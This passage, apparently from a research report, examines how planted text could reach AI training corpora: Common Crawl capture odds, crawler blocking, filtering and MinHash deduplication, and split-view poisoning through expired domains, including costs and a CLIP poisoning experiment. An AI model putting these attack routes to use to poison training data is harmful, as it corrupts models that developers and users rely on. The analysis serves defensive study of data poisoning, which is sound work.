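If each of those domains had used a budget of 1,000 pages, the crawl would have needed 33.1 billion captures, about fifteen times its actual size. A small site should expect fewer than the average of 65 pages, because a few enormous sites raise that average. Even at the average, only about a third of the beekeeper's pages would be in that crawl. The Search Engine Journal author, whose site already had readers and links, found 42 of its 97 pages in the July crawl.

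Only 0.7 billion of the August pages, about a third of the crawl, came from addresses that the crawler had never visited before. A new site competes for that third with new pages on established sites, and it may not be crawled at all. The link graph for June to August 2026 contains 119.7 million domains, more than three times as many as the August crawl captured.

For a single page, the result is a wait of unpredictable length. If a page has the same chance p of capture in every crawl, its chance of at least one capture in n crawls is:

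P(captured at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a page had a 5% chance of capture in each monthly crawl, it would have a 26% chance of capture within six crawls, 46% within a year and 71% within two years. In practice the chance varies, because a page's score rises while it waits and falls while the crawler finds no new links to it. Even so, the crawler could easily capture an attacker's page too late for a particular model's data cut-off.

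Crawlers can also capture more pages from a site over time. DFRLab counted 37 captured articles from the English-language site of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

### The developers' own crawlers

OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawls, so a page can reach a commercial model without going through Common Crawl. OpenAI's documentation for website owners describes three programs. GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use for training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's request calls for it. Anthropic divides these tasks the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A newspaper can therefore refuse GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

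A site's server log can help distinguish crawling for pretraining from retrieval. If the log shows a visit from ChatGPT-User, somebody's conversation probably prompted it, so it is weak evidence that the page was collected for training. A visit from GPTBot is better evidence, but it shows only that OpenAI fetched the page, which OpenAI may still filter out. Common Crawl advises site owners to look in their logs for CCBot (its own crawler), GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and to check whether their hosting service is blocking them.

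Commercial crawlers differ from Common Crawl mainly in how much outsiders can check. Common Crawl publishes the pages it stores, its link graph and an index of addresses, so anyone can look up whether it captured a page and when. OpenAI and Anthropic tell site owners how to recognise and refuse their crawlers, but do not publish their rankings, page budgets or stored pages. A page missing from Common Crawl could still be in a private collection, so outsiders cannot use Common Crawl's capture rates to determine whether a commercial developer has a given page.

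Traffic figures give a rough idea of how active the companies' crawlers are. Cloudflare, whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors, publishes such figures through its Radar service. The *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) from SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation tools, uses them to compare operators. Apple's share of all bot traffic rose from 1.5% in January 2026 to 4.5% in September, while Google's fell by about ten percentage points. Amazon and Ahrefs, whose crawler collects data for marketers, each had a little over 4%.

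These figures are shares of requests, so an operator's share can fall while its crawler fetches more pages. They also combine crawling for training with crawling for search and other uses. They include Anthropic only from June 2026, when Radar expanded its list of bots, so they cannot show how ClaudeBot's traffic changed over the year.

### How far blocking has spread

Site owners can refuse crawlers by disallowing them in robots.txt, blocking them with a firewall, or sending Common Crawl a legal request to stay away. Common Crawl publishes a list of every such request it has received.

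*Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, a summary by the marketing agency Relevant Audience, reports that about 492,000 sites mention CCBot in their robots.txt and roughly 95% of those block it. The blocking sites, about 467,000 in all, are equal to only 1.4% of the number of domains in the August 2026 crawl, but they are often the ones a developer would most like to have. The summary also cites a measurement by the marketing-software company BuzzStream, in which 75% of top US and UK publishers blocked AI training crawlers.

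More than 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, an older public corpus made from Common Crawl, also became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024, according to research cited in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *Anti-AI in the Wild* itself studies people who go further than blocking, for example by setting traps that feed crawlers endless generated pages. Some of these pages have already reached Common Crawl.

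Counts of robots.txt files don't include blocks made at the firewall. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. That month, Cloudflare made blocking the default for new customers, so the owner of a new site now has to allow AI crawlers explicitly. Burns warns that such defaults keep crawlers out without the site's owner noticing, so the beekeeper could do everything else right and still have a site the crawler can't reach.

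Common Crawl has been getting smaller over the same period. In July 2025 it captured 2.42 billion pages from 39 million domains (Vaughan, 2025, *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*). By August 2026 it captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, 15% fewer domains. The announcements do not give a cause, so blocking may not be the reason. The number of domains in the archive's link graph also fell from 207.6 million in the summer of 2025 to 97.7 million in that autumn's release, then rose to 134.2 million by February 2026, which is too erratic to reflect the spread of blocking alone.

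### Whether blocking leaves more planted text behind

When reputable sites block a model developer's crawler, planted pages make up a larger share of what remains, because a site that wants to influence the model has no reason to block it. The size of the increase depends on how many genuine pages disappear. For example, if 10 of a corpus's 1,000 pages on a subject are planted and all 10 stay, the planted share starts at 1% and rises as genuine pages disappear.

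| Genuine pages that leave | Genuine pages left | Planted share of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 1.0% |
| 28% | 713 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 495 | 2.0% |
| 75% | 248 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 99 | 9.2% |

Losing a quarter or even half of the genuine pages on a subject makes fairly little difference to the planted pages' share. That share rises steeply only when nearly all the genuine pages are lost, which could happen on a subject that a handful of newspapers cover and few other people write about.

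Blocking could also help planted pages indirectly. If a newspaper blocks the crawler, its links disappear from the web graph, and small honest sites that ranked well because of those links may rank lower. Filters that compare a page with others on the same topic may also rate the remaining pages, including planted ones, more favourably. These are inferences from how the systems work, and a developer could test them by removing the blocking sites from an old snapshot and running its usual pipeline on the rest.

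A larger planted share would matter mainly for belief manipulation, since no genuine text competes with a backdoor's trigger. Even there, it may matter less than expected. The shift in Graf and colleagues' models depended roughly on the absolute amount of poison, although the larger corpora presumably held more genuine text on the same companies. But the models trained on larger corpora were also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the genuine text.

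The effect is also limited because blocking only stops future crawls. If a site starts blocking in 2025, earlier snapshots still hold its old pages unless Common Crawl removes them. A corpus made from a decade of snapshots therefore still has plenty of good reporting on events before 2023. It will have less on recent events, and propagandists are likely to plant false stories about recent news.

Groups that depend on Common Crawl are also more exposed than the largest companies. A company with enough money can license the archive of a newspaper that blocks its crawler, restoring reliable text to its corpus. A university team working from public snapshots usually can't, so it has to compensate by being stricter about the sources that remain.

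## Text extraction, quality filters and deduplication

Developers still have to turn the pages Common Crawl stores into training text, and this stage removes far more than it keeps. Three teams have described the process in detail. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) gathered every snapshot from before 2023 into a pool of 200 billion documents so that researchers could compare ways of selecting from it, and used their own best recipe to make the DCLM-Baseline corpus. Ettinger and colleagues adapted much of that recipe for the web portion of Dolma 3.

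| Corpus | Starting point | What remained | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 36 trillion tokens, after basic filters | 15 trillion tokens | 42% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 240 trillion tokens of extracted text | 3.8 trillion tokens | 1.6% |
| Dolma 3, web portion | 252.6 billion documents | 3.15 billion documents | 1.2% |

FineWeb's filtering looks lenient only because its count starts after the language filter and basic rules, which make some of the largest cuts. Dolma 3's figure counts documents, including repeated captures of the same pages, rather than tokens.

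### From raw HTML to running text

The HTML of a stored page contains menus, cookie notices, advertisements and links to other pages as well as the article. Common Crawl publishes a plain-text version of each page alongside the raw one, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much of the menu text. They instead used trafilatura, an open-source program that tries to extract the main text.

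Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of text extractor affects model performance. They extracted text in three ways, applied the same filters to each result, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. They then scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's own plain text scored 20.7, compared with 24.5 for trafilatura's output and 24.1 for that of another program, resiliparse. Li and colleagues chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

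The Olmo team also used resiliparse, and for many older snapshots they reused the text that Li and colleagues had extracted. If resiliparse dropped a passage from one of those pages, the passage is missing from both corpora.

### Blocklists, language and simple rules

The next filter checks only a page's address, against a blocklist. FineWeb's blocklist removes adult sites, and Dolma 3's longer one also covers known spam sites. A blocklist can stop only sites already on it.

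A small classifier called fastText then estimates which language the text is in. FineWeb drops pages that score below 0.65 for English. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024) reports that this step removed 61.7% of the data in the first version of the Dolma corpus. Most of the web archive is not in English, so an English-only corpus loses more than half of it regardless of quality. Hugging Face has since adapted its pipeline to other languages under the name FineWeb2.

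The remaining text has to pass a set of simple rules about its form. Many of these rules come from C4, a dataset built from a single 2019 snapshot. C4 excludes lines that do not end in a punctuation mark or that mention JavaScript or a cookie policy. It also excludes whole pages that are very short, contain a word from a list of offensive words, or include a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code.

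Penedo and colleagues tried C4's rules on the same snapshot. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens, and the others together removed about 7%. They kept the others and replaced the punctuation rule with three milder ones of their own:

- Removing pages on which very few lines end in punctuation cut 10% of the tokens.
- Removing pages with a lot of text in duplicated lines cut 12%.
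- Removing pages made up mostly of very short lines cut 4%.

Some pages break more than one rule, so the three rules together removed about 22%. C4 ended up with about 172 billion tokens, and FineWeb averages about 156 billion per snapshot.

To design the new rules, Penedo and colleagues compared two portions of a 2013 snapshot, one of which had produced a better model. They measured more than 50 statistics on both, such as average line length, and found 16 cut-offs that separated the better text from the worse. They then applied each cut-off to the 2019 snapshot, trained small models on the remaining text, and kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores most.

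For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a similar list and added filters for common spam phrases and for pages with too many symbols. The blocklist, language filter and rules together reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, a cut of 84.6%.

Rules like these are likely to reject a page of repeated slogans or disconnected keywords, but they will usually accept ordinary paragraphs. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned documents, which mixed ordinary prose with random tokens, through such rules.

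Evidence from the first Dolma suggests that passing one filter does not make a page likely to pass the next. Soldaini and colleagues found that their quality rules, toxicity filters and deduplication removed largely different text. Their quality rules also barely changed the proportions of text that a separate model had rated as more or less like Wikipedia. This is a reason to multiply the survival rates of the separate steps, as Graf and colleagues' formula does.

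### How MinHash finds near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find because identical documents have the same hash, a number computed from a document's text. In Dolma 3, removing exact copies eliminated 67% of the documents that had passed the rules and left 12.8 billion.

But if two newspapers print the same agency story under different headers, the two pages have different hashes. To find such near-copies, a developer needs a measure of how similar two texts are. FineWeb treats each document as the set of all its sequences of five consecutive words. The sentence "the bees left the hive at dawn" contains three of them, starting with "the", "bees" and "left". The Jaccard similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences that appear in either:

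s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and texts that share no sequence have a similarity of 0. Suppose two newspapers print the same 500-word story and each adds 60 words of its own at the end. Each page has 556 sequences, and they share 496, so the similarity is 496 / 616, or about 0.81.

Nobody can compute this for every pair of documents on the web, because 12.8 billion documents form about 80 billion billion pairs. MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder described in 1997, makes the search possible. A hash function assigns a number to each sequence in a document, and the program keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly s, because the smallest number overall is equally likely to come from any sequence in either document, and the two minimums match only if both documents contain that sequence.

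A single match would be weak evidence, so FineWeb computes 112 numbers for each document, each with a different hash function. It divides these into 14 bands of 8 and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one band. It can find these duplicates by grouping documents that have the same numbers in a band, without comparing every pair.

The probability of a match follows from a few steps. Two documents agree on all r numbers in a band with probability sʳ, so they fail to match in that band with probability 1 − sʳ. They fail in all b bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the program matches them is therefore:

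P(match) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With FineWeb's values, r = 8 and b = 14, a similarity of 0.75 gives:

0.75⁸ = 0.100

(1 − 0.100)¹⁴ = 0.228

P(match) = 1 − 0.228 = 0.772, or about 77%

The table shows this probability at three levels of similarity. It also gives the result for the 450 bands of 20 used for RefinedWeb, the corpus made for the Falcon models.

| Similarity s | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
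|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

Both settings catch nearly all close copies. RefinedWeb's setting separates these copies more sharply from texts that are only half alike, but it needs 9,000 hash functions per document instead of FineWeb's 112. Penedo and colleagues judged that the savings in computing and storage were worth the extra mistakes. The two newspapers' versions of the agency story would match in FineWeb about 93% of the time.

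### Why a thousand copies usually become one

If someone publishes identical copies of an essay on a thousand websites, deduplication keeps only one. If each site changes the essay a little, MinHash matches most pairs, and FineWeb groups the matches into clusters. When document A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C did not match directly. FineWeb then keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster.

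This linking makes the method stricter on large groups than the table suggests. Suppose the thousand versions were only 0.5 similar to one another. Any two would have a 5.3% chance of matching, so each version would match about 53 others on average, and a single match would put it in a cluster. Most of the thousand would end up in very few clusters. A campaign with many pages on the web may therefore add only a handful of documents to the corpus.

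After MinHash had grouped similar documents, the Olmo team calculated the true similarity of the pairs within each group to prevent accidental matches. They then kept the most recently crawled document. This usually preserves the corrected version of a newspaper article, but it would also keep the later version of a page that somebody had tampered with. The step removed 23% of the remaining documents and left 9.8 billion.

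For this step the team divided the documents into 32 parts and searched each one separately. If they assigned documents to parts at random, the search could not have matched near-copies in different parts, and up to 32 copies of a widely copied text might have survived. That would still be far fewer than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

Whole-document comparison also misses a paragraph that someone pastes into many otherwise different pages. The Olmo team therefore searched the corpus for long passages that appeared more than once and deleted the repeats, keeping at least one copy of each. This removed 14% of the text, mostly headers, footers and other standard wording. The same step would delete most copies of a long paragraph an attacker had placed on hundreds of sites.

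MinHash compares wording, so it does not flag two pages as duplicates if they make the same argument in different words. Li and colleagues tried SemDedup, which removes texts with similar content even if the wording differs. The resulting model scored 27.1 on their 22 tasks, slightly below the 27.5 of a model trained without it. A developer who cares only about benchmark scores has little reason to use SemDedup, although it might help someone looking for coordinated campaigns.

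### Deduplicating one snapshot or all of them

A page that stays online appears in many Common Crawl snapshots, so a developer must decide whether to deduplicate within each snapshot or across all of them.

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all snapshots, working from newest to oldest and deleting any document that matched one they had already kept. The oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text, and the corpus shrank from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. To their surprise, a model trained on a sample of the result did little better than one trained on text they had not deduplicated.

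In a web crawl snapshot from late 2013, global deduplication kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. Researchers removed the duplicates within the deleted text, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the text that had been kept. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, badly formatted pages and incoherent lists of keywords.

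This is probably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots. The procedure kept a later copy of these pages and deleted the one from 2013, so the remaining 2013 data was mostly text that later crawls never captured again.

For the final FineWeb, the team deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens before the last rules and produced better models. It also kept one copy of a page for every snapshot that captured it. If an attacker copies a text to a hundred sites in one month, FineWeb will probably contain it once from that month, but a single page that stays online and appears in forty snapshots can be in FineWeb forty times. An old, stable site therefore has more weight in the corpus than a sudden burst of new ones. This helps established reference sites, but it would also help a long-running propaganda site.

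Ettinger and colleagues later chose global deduplication for Dolma 3, despite the FineWeb result. They knew of research suggesting that frequently duplicated pages tend to be better, but they accepted the loss of that information and planned to reintroduce repetition later, based on a quality score. In Dolma 3, a page found in forty snapshots becomes one document, and its score determines whether it appears in the training data several times, once or not at all.

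The two teams' results are compatible, since Penedo and colleagues found that global deduplication alone leaves too much poor text, and the Olmo team added a step that discards much of it. A planted page benefits in FineWeb from staying online, whereas in Dolma 3 it benefits from resembling the text that the classifier scores highly.

### Learned quality scores

Rules can catch a page with too many symbols, but they can't distinguish a clear explanation from a dull product description. Developers increasingly use machine-learning classifiers to make that distinction, usually after deduplication.

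To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of educational text, Penedo and colleagues asked Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. Under their prompt, a page earns its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, and further points for being coherent, relevant to a school curriculum and easy to follow. The researchers asked for school-level material because they did not want the model to favour highly technical pages.

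Running a model as large as Llama on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller one to imitate Llama's grades on 410,000 of the pages. On the other 50,000, the small model scored 82% on a measure that penalises both missed pages and false alarms, with Llama's grades treated as the correct answers. The score therefore measures how well the small model copied Llama, not whether a teacher would agree with either model.

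The researchers kept pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, about 9%. Training on the smaller corpus raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions.

For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues used a filter that needs less compute. They trained a simple fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of filtered web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier learned which words and pairs of words distinguish the two groups, and they kept the 10% of web documents that scored highest.

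They compared this filter with several alternatives, again by training a small model on the data each one selected. The scores below are on the same 22 tasks.

| Filter added after rules and deduplication | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Top 20% of pages by PageRank | 26.1 |
| A language model's opinion of whether each page would be useful | 28.6 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia, books and academic papers, judged by a small language model | 29.0 |
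| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The choice of good examples also mattered. In a separate test, a larger model scored 41.0 when the same kind of classifier filtered its training data using the instructions and Reddit explanations as good examples, but only 35.7 when the classifier used Wikipedia. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

The Olmo team trained a similar classifier and added two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples. Another classifier had assigned each page to one of 24 topics. Within each topic, the team sorted the pages into 20 tiers by quality score, which gave 480 groups, and chose how often to use each group. In one example, they discard the lowest 40% of a topic's text and use the top 5% seven times.

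About a third of the 9.7 billion web documents that reached this step ended up in the training mix. This filter was looser than that of Li and colleagues, who kept 10%. However, the Olmo team used the highest-scoring documents several times, so these documents make up a larger share of the training text than of the selected documents.

### Stricter selection since 2025

Newer corpora select pages more carefully by topic and format. *DataComp-LM* applied one quality threshold to the whole web, so a topic's share of the corpus depended on how well its pages scored. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts pages by topic and by format, such as news article or forum thread, and then adjusts the share of each. Models trained with adjusted shares averaged 54.6% across nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for a baseline that used only the usual filtering rules and deduplication. Adjusting topics alone raised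 the score on easy science questions from 62.2% to 70.3% but slightly lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense.

To choose the shares for Dolma 3, the Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted equations to predict how any new mixture would score on each test, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. Science, mathematics and software make up a much larger share of that mixture than of the web. This leaves less room for a planted page on politics or celebrities than the raw web would suggest. *CuraWeb* (2026) goes further by optimising quality, redundancy and diversity jointly.

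Selection becomes even stricter near the end of training. Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains 18.3 million Common Crawl documents, about one in 530 of those left after deduplication.

The Olmo team used its own crawler to collect 238 million academic PDFs for Dolma 3, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. The team removed files with too many spam or marketing keywords, and used language models to help find and remove documents containing private personal information. After all the filters, 108 million (45%) were left. This share is much higher than for web pages because the team had already done most of the selection by choosing which sites to crawl.

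### Why no step checks whether a claim is true

Suppose a beekeeper writes a clear lesson for schoolchildren that says bees have eight legs. The page's web address isn't on a blocklist, the text is in English, the sentences end in full stops, and no other page has the same text. The quality classifiers would probably score it highly because it looks like educational writing. A lesson with the correct number, six, would pass the filters in the same way.

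The developers designed these steps for purposes other than checking accuracy. The rules remove text that looks like menus, code or spam, and the language filter removes non-English text. The educational prompt instructs Llama to score pages on relevance, coherence and suitability for children, and none of its five points depends on accuracy. Llama might still have given lower scores to some pages with errors, although the prompt did not require this. The smaller model that graded the whole corpus could learn to do the same only if errors were common enough in its training examples and shared recognisable features.

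*DataComp-LM*'s classifier uses even less information, because its features are words and pairs of words. It would give almost the same score to "six legs" and "eight legs". Its good examples may also be inaccurate, since they include popular explanations from Reddit, which can be wrong.

Soldaini and colleagues warn in a footnote that the term "quality filter" is misleading. Readers may think the filters select informative or comprehensive text, but Soldaini and colleagues call the selection criteria "inherently ideological".

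Checking claims directly would require a trusted source to compare them with and, for billions of pages, a program that could find each claim, understand it in context and judge it. A strong language model could do some of this, but it would introduce its own errors and do poorly on recent events and on subjects where good sources disagree. A cruder approach is to judge the source instead of the claim. The PageRank filter in Li and colleagues' comparison did something like this by favouring pages that other sites link to, and it produced a worse model than no filter. The test did not measure whether the model had learned fewer falsehoods, so the filter might still be useful to a developer who cared about accuracy.

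Choosing filters by benchmark score indirectly favors accurate text to some extent. Penedo, Li and Ettinger's teams all kept the filters whose models answered more test questions correctly, and many of those questions are about facts, so a filter that let in mostly false science would do badly. But a few hundred false pages on one subject, among billions, would not change the score noticeably, particularly if no benchmark question covered that subject.

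FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours pages about history, culture and politics, and reduces the share of pages on travel, entertainment and business. Well-organised historical essays on a propaganda site could therefore be more likely to pass the filter than an accurate hotel guide. To exclude such a site deliberately, the developer would have to filter by publisher.

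## Expired domains and pages that change after listing

Curation filters examine the copy of a page that a crawler fetched, and most text corpora keep that copy. Some datasets contain only web addresses, however, so their users have to fetch the content again, perhaps years later. By then somebody else may control the address and can replace the content. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues describe this attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) and call it split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different content at the same address.

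### Datasets that are lists of links

Most datasets of this kind pair images with captions. LAION-5B, from the non-profit LAION, lists the web addresses and captions of more than five billion images. Copies of the images would take up several hundred terabytes and could breach copyright or privacy law, so LAION publishes only the list. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) reports that the developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen all trained on parts of LAION-5B.

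Domain names are a weak point because the holder must pay a regular fee, and if the payments stop, anyone can register the name. Suppose that in 2021 a dataset lists the address of a photograph of a loaf on a bakery's website, with the caption "fresh sourdough". The bakery closes, its domain lapses, and a stranger buys the domain and puts a different picture at the same address. A student who downloads the dataset in 2024 receives the stranger's picture with the sourdough caption.

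The stranger can't change the caption, which is in the published list. But the stranger doesn't need to know when the student will download the dataset, because the new picture stays online as long as the stranger keeps paying for the domain. Timing matters much more in frontrunning, the other attack in the same paper, which involves editing Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot.

### What a small budget could buy

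Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. In May and August 2022, they looked up every domain from each of two data centres and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed to find it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar offered it for sale, excluding names that speculators already held. They calculated how much of each dataset a buyer could control by spending $1,000 on the domains that hosted the most images per dollar.

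| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Complete downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given |
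| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

The three oldest datasets, which contain pictures of faces, have the largest share of their images on expired domains because owners have had longer to let the domains lapse. New datasets can be exposed too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would buy control of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

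At the prices Google Domains charged in July 2023, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, at roughly a tenth of a cent per image. Earlier experiments had poisoned image-text models with 0.01% of the data. For a $1,000 budget, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures (0.02% to 0.79%) than its table does, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

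### Whether anyone still downloads the images

Buying an expired domain achieves nothing if everyone interested in the dataset already has a copy. To test whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each one, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded requests to them from August 2022 onwards.

Their server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. To identify dataset downloads, they looked at each request's IP address, which roughly identifies the computer or network it came from. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including some from each of the six, and at least half its requests were for that dataset. For CC3M, 64 of the 2,401 IP addresses that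 requested images met both conditions.

By this measure, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times in six months. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spreads a download over several machines or downloads only part of a dataset. People rarely download the largest lists in full, but they often use smaller collections made from them.

The order of the requests also suggests that these were real downloads. Conceptual 12M lists its images in random order, yet many IP addresses requested them in exactly that order, which only a program working through the list would do. About 77% of the traffic carried the browser label that img2dataset, a popular free download tool, sends.

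### The one model that Carlini and colleagues poisoned

Carlini and colleagues avoided poisoning anyone else's dataset by answering every image request with an error message. Downloaders skipped the image, as they would have if the domain had stayed unregistered. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

To test whether the attack would work, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with descriptions. They replaced only images on domains that somebody could have bought for a total of $1,000, and left the captions unchanged.

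In one test, researchers chose ten words, such as "apple". For each word, they found 1,000 images whose captions already contained it and replaced them all with copies of one unrelated picture. The trained model mislabeled that picture for six of the ten words. In another test, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which relies on CLIP, flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe, and succeeded with nine.

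Each target required poisoning only 0.00025% of the dataset. A few examples were enough because they all taught the model the same thing, as with the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models. But Carlini and colleagues trained only one model, on images, so their success rates are weak evidence about language models.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack by searching for domains that had changed owners and were serving different images from those in the original dataset. For CC3M, where they had the original files, they found one such domain, and its new owner was answering every request with an advertisement.

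In LAION-400M, about 175 million images, or 43%, had changed noticeably by April 2022, five months after release. Carlini and colleagues checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence that the attack wasn't common in 2022, but it doesn't rule out a small attack. The check would also have missed someone who broke into a website and changed its pictures without buying the domain.

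### Why text corpora are much less exposed

FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 3 all contain the text itself. Someone who downloads FineWeb today receives the bakery's page as Common Crawl stored it, even if the stranger has since changed it. Carlini and colleagues also give a figure of 0.24% for expired domains in the text corpus RefinedWeb, but they don't explain what they counted. The public release of RefinedWeb contains text, so buying those domains would not change it.

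An expired domain matters to a text corpus only if a later crawl fetches it again. The buyer could get pages crawled sooner than someone who starts a new site with only one inbound link. Other sites may still link to the expired domain, which helps its position in Common Crawl's ranking, and the crawler may still have the domain's old addresses in its database.

But the stranger's pages would still have to survive curation, and the bakery's original pages would remain in the earlier snapshots. With a list of images, the attacker knows in advance that downloaders will request a particular address, whereas buying an old domain to get into a text corpus only improves the odds of being crawled. Nobody appears to have measured by how much, although a researcher could estimate it by comparing domain registration records with Common Crawl's public index.

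Some text datasets do depend on links. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 122 million documents and 314 billion tokens from German academic websites. The release includes an index with information about each document and a tool for retrieving them, but not the text.

A buyer of expired domains would have few opportunities in the crawl, since it started from about 150 domains of doctorate-granting institutions and stayed within them. Universities seldom let their main domain lapse. A similar list of small businesses and personal blogs would be much more vulnerable.

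### Checking that the content is the same

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each item. Deduplication programs use hashes to find identical documents, and the same idea can detect a changed file. The maintainer runs the original image x through a cryptographic hash function H, such as SHA-256, and publishes the result, h = H(x), next to the address. A user who later downloads x′ from that address keeps it only if:

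H(x′) = h

If even one pixel differs, the hashes will almost certainly not match. The function is also designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different image with the same hash. The stranger could still buy the bakery's domain, but any replacement picture would fail the check.

Unfortunately, honest website owners change their files all the time. They compress pictures to make pages load faster, or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023:

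| CC3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the 2018 copy | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

A check that rejected every changed image would have discarded 62% of the images that were still available. Nearly all of those changes must have been innocent, because only about 1% of the dataset, or some 34,000 images, was on expired domains.

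A maintainer could keep many more images by using a perceptual hash, which stays roughly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. COYO-700M uses one. However, an attacker can adjust a malicious picture until its perceptual hash matches the original, so it protects mainly against accidental changes. A maintainer could also use registration records to remove every domain that has changed owners since the list was made. This would keep the compressed pictures, but would not help if someone had hacked the site.

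For text, exact checks may be even harder to use. Idahl and colleagues identify each document by part of the SHA-256 hash of its extracted text, so a user could check whether a page has changed. But they compute the hash without cleaning up the text first, so correcting one typing error would change it. Exact checks may suit PDFs better, since 58% of the distinct PDF texts appeared in more than one of the project's 26 crawls, compared with 32% of the web-page texts.

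Hashes don't help with a new Common Crawl snapshot, because web pages are supposed to change and have no approved version to compare against. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. For text, this rule would conflict with deduplication, so a developer would have to record how many sites carried a passage before removing the extra copies. The rule would also penalise original reporting that only one newspaper has published.

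### How the maintainers responded

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. The maintainers of six (CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) then added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that checks the hashes during download.

The checks work only if people use them. PubFig and FaceScrub already published hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. LAION-400M's hashes are optional, which the researchers attribute to users preferring an accurate model to a secure one, an understandable preference given what happened to CC3M.

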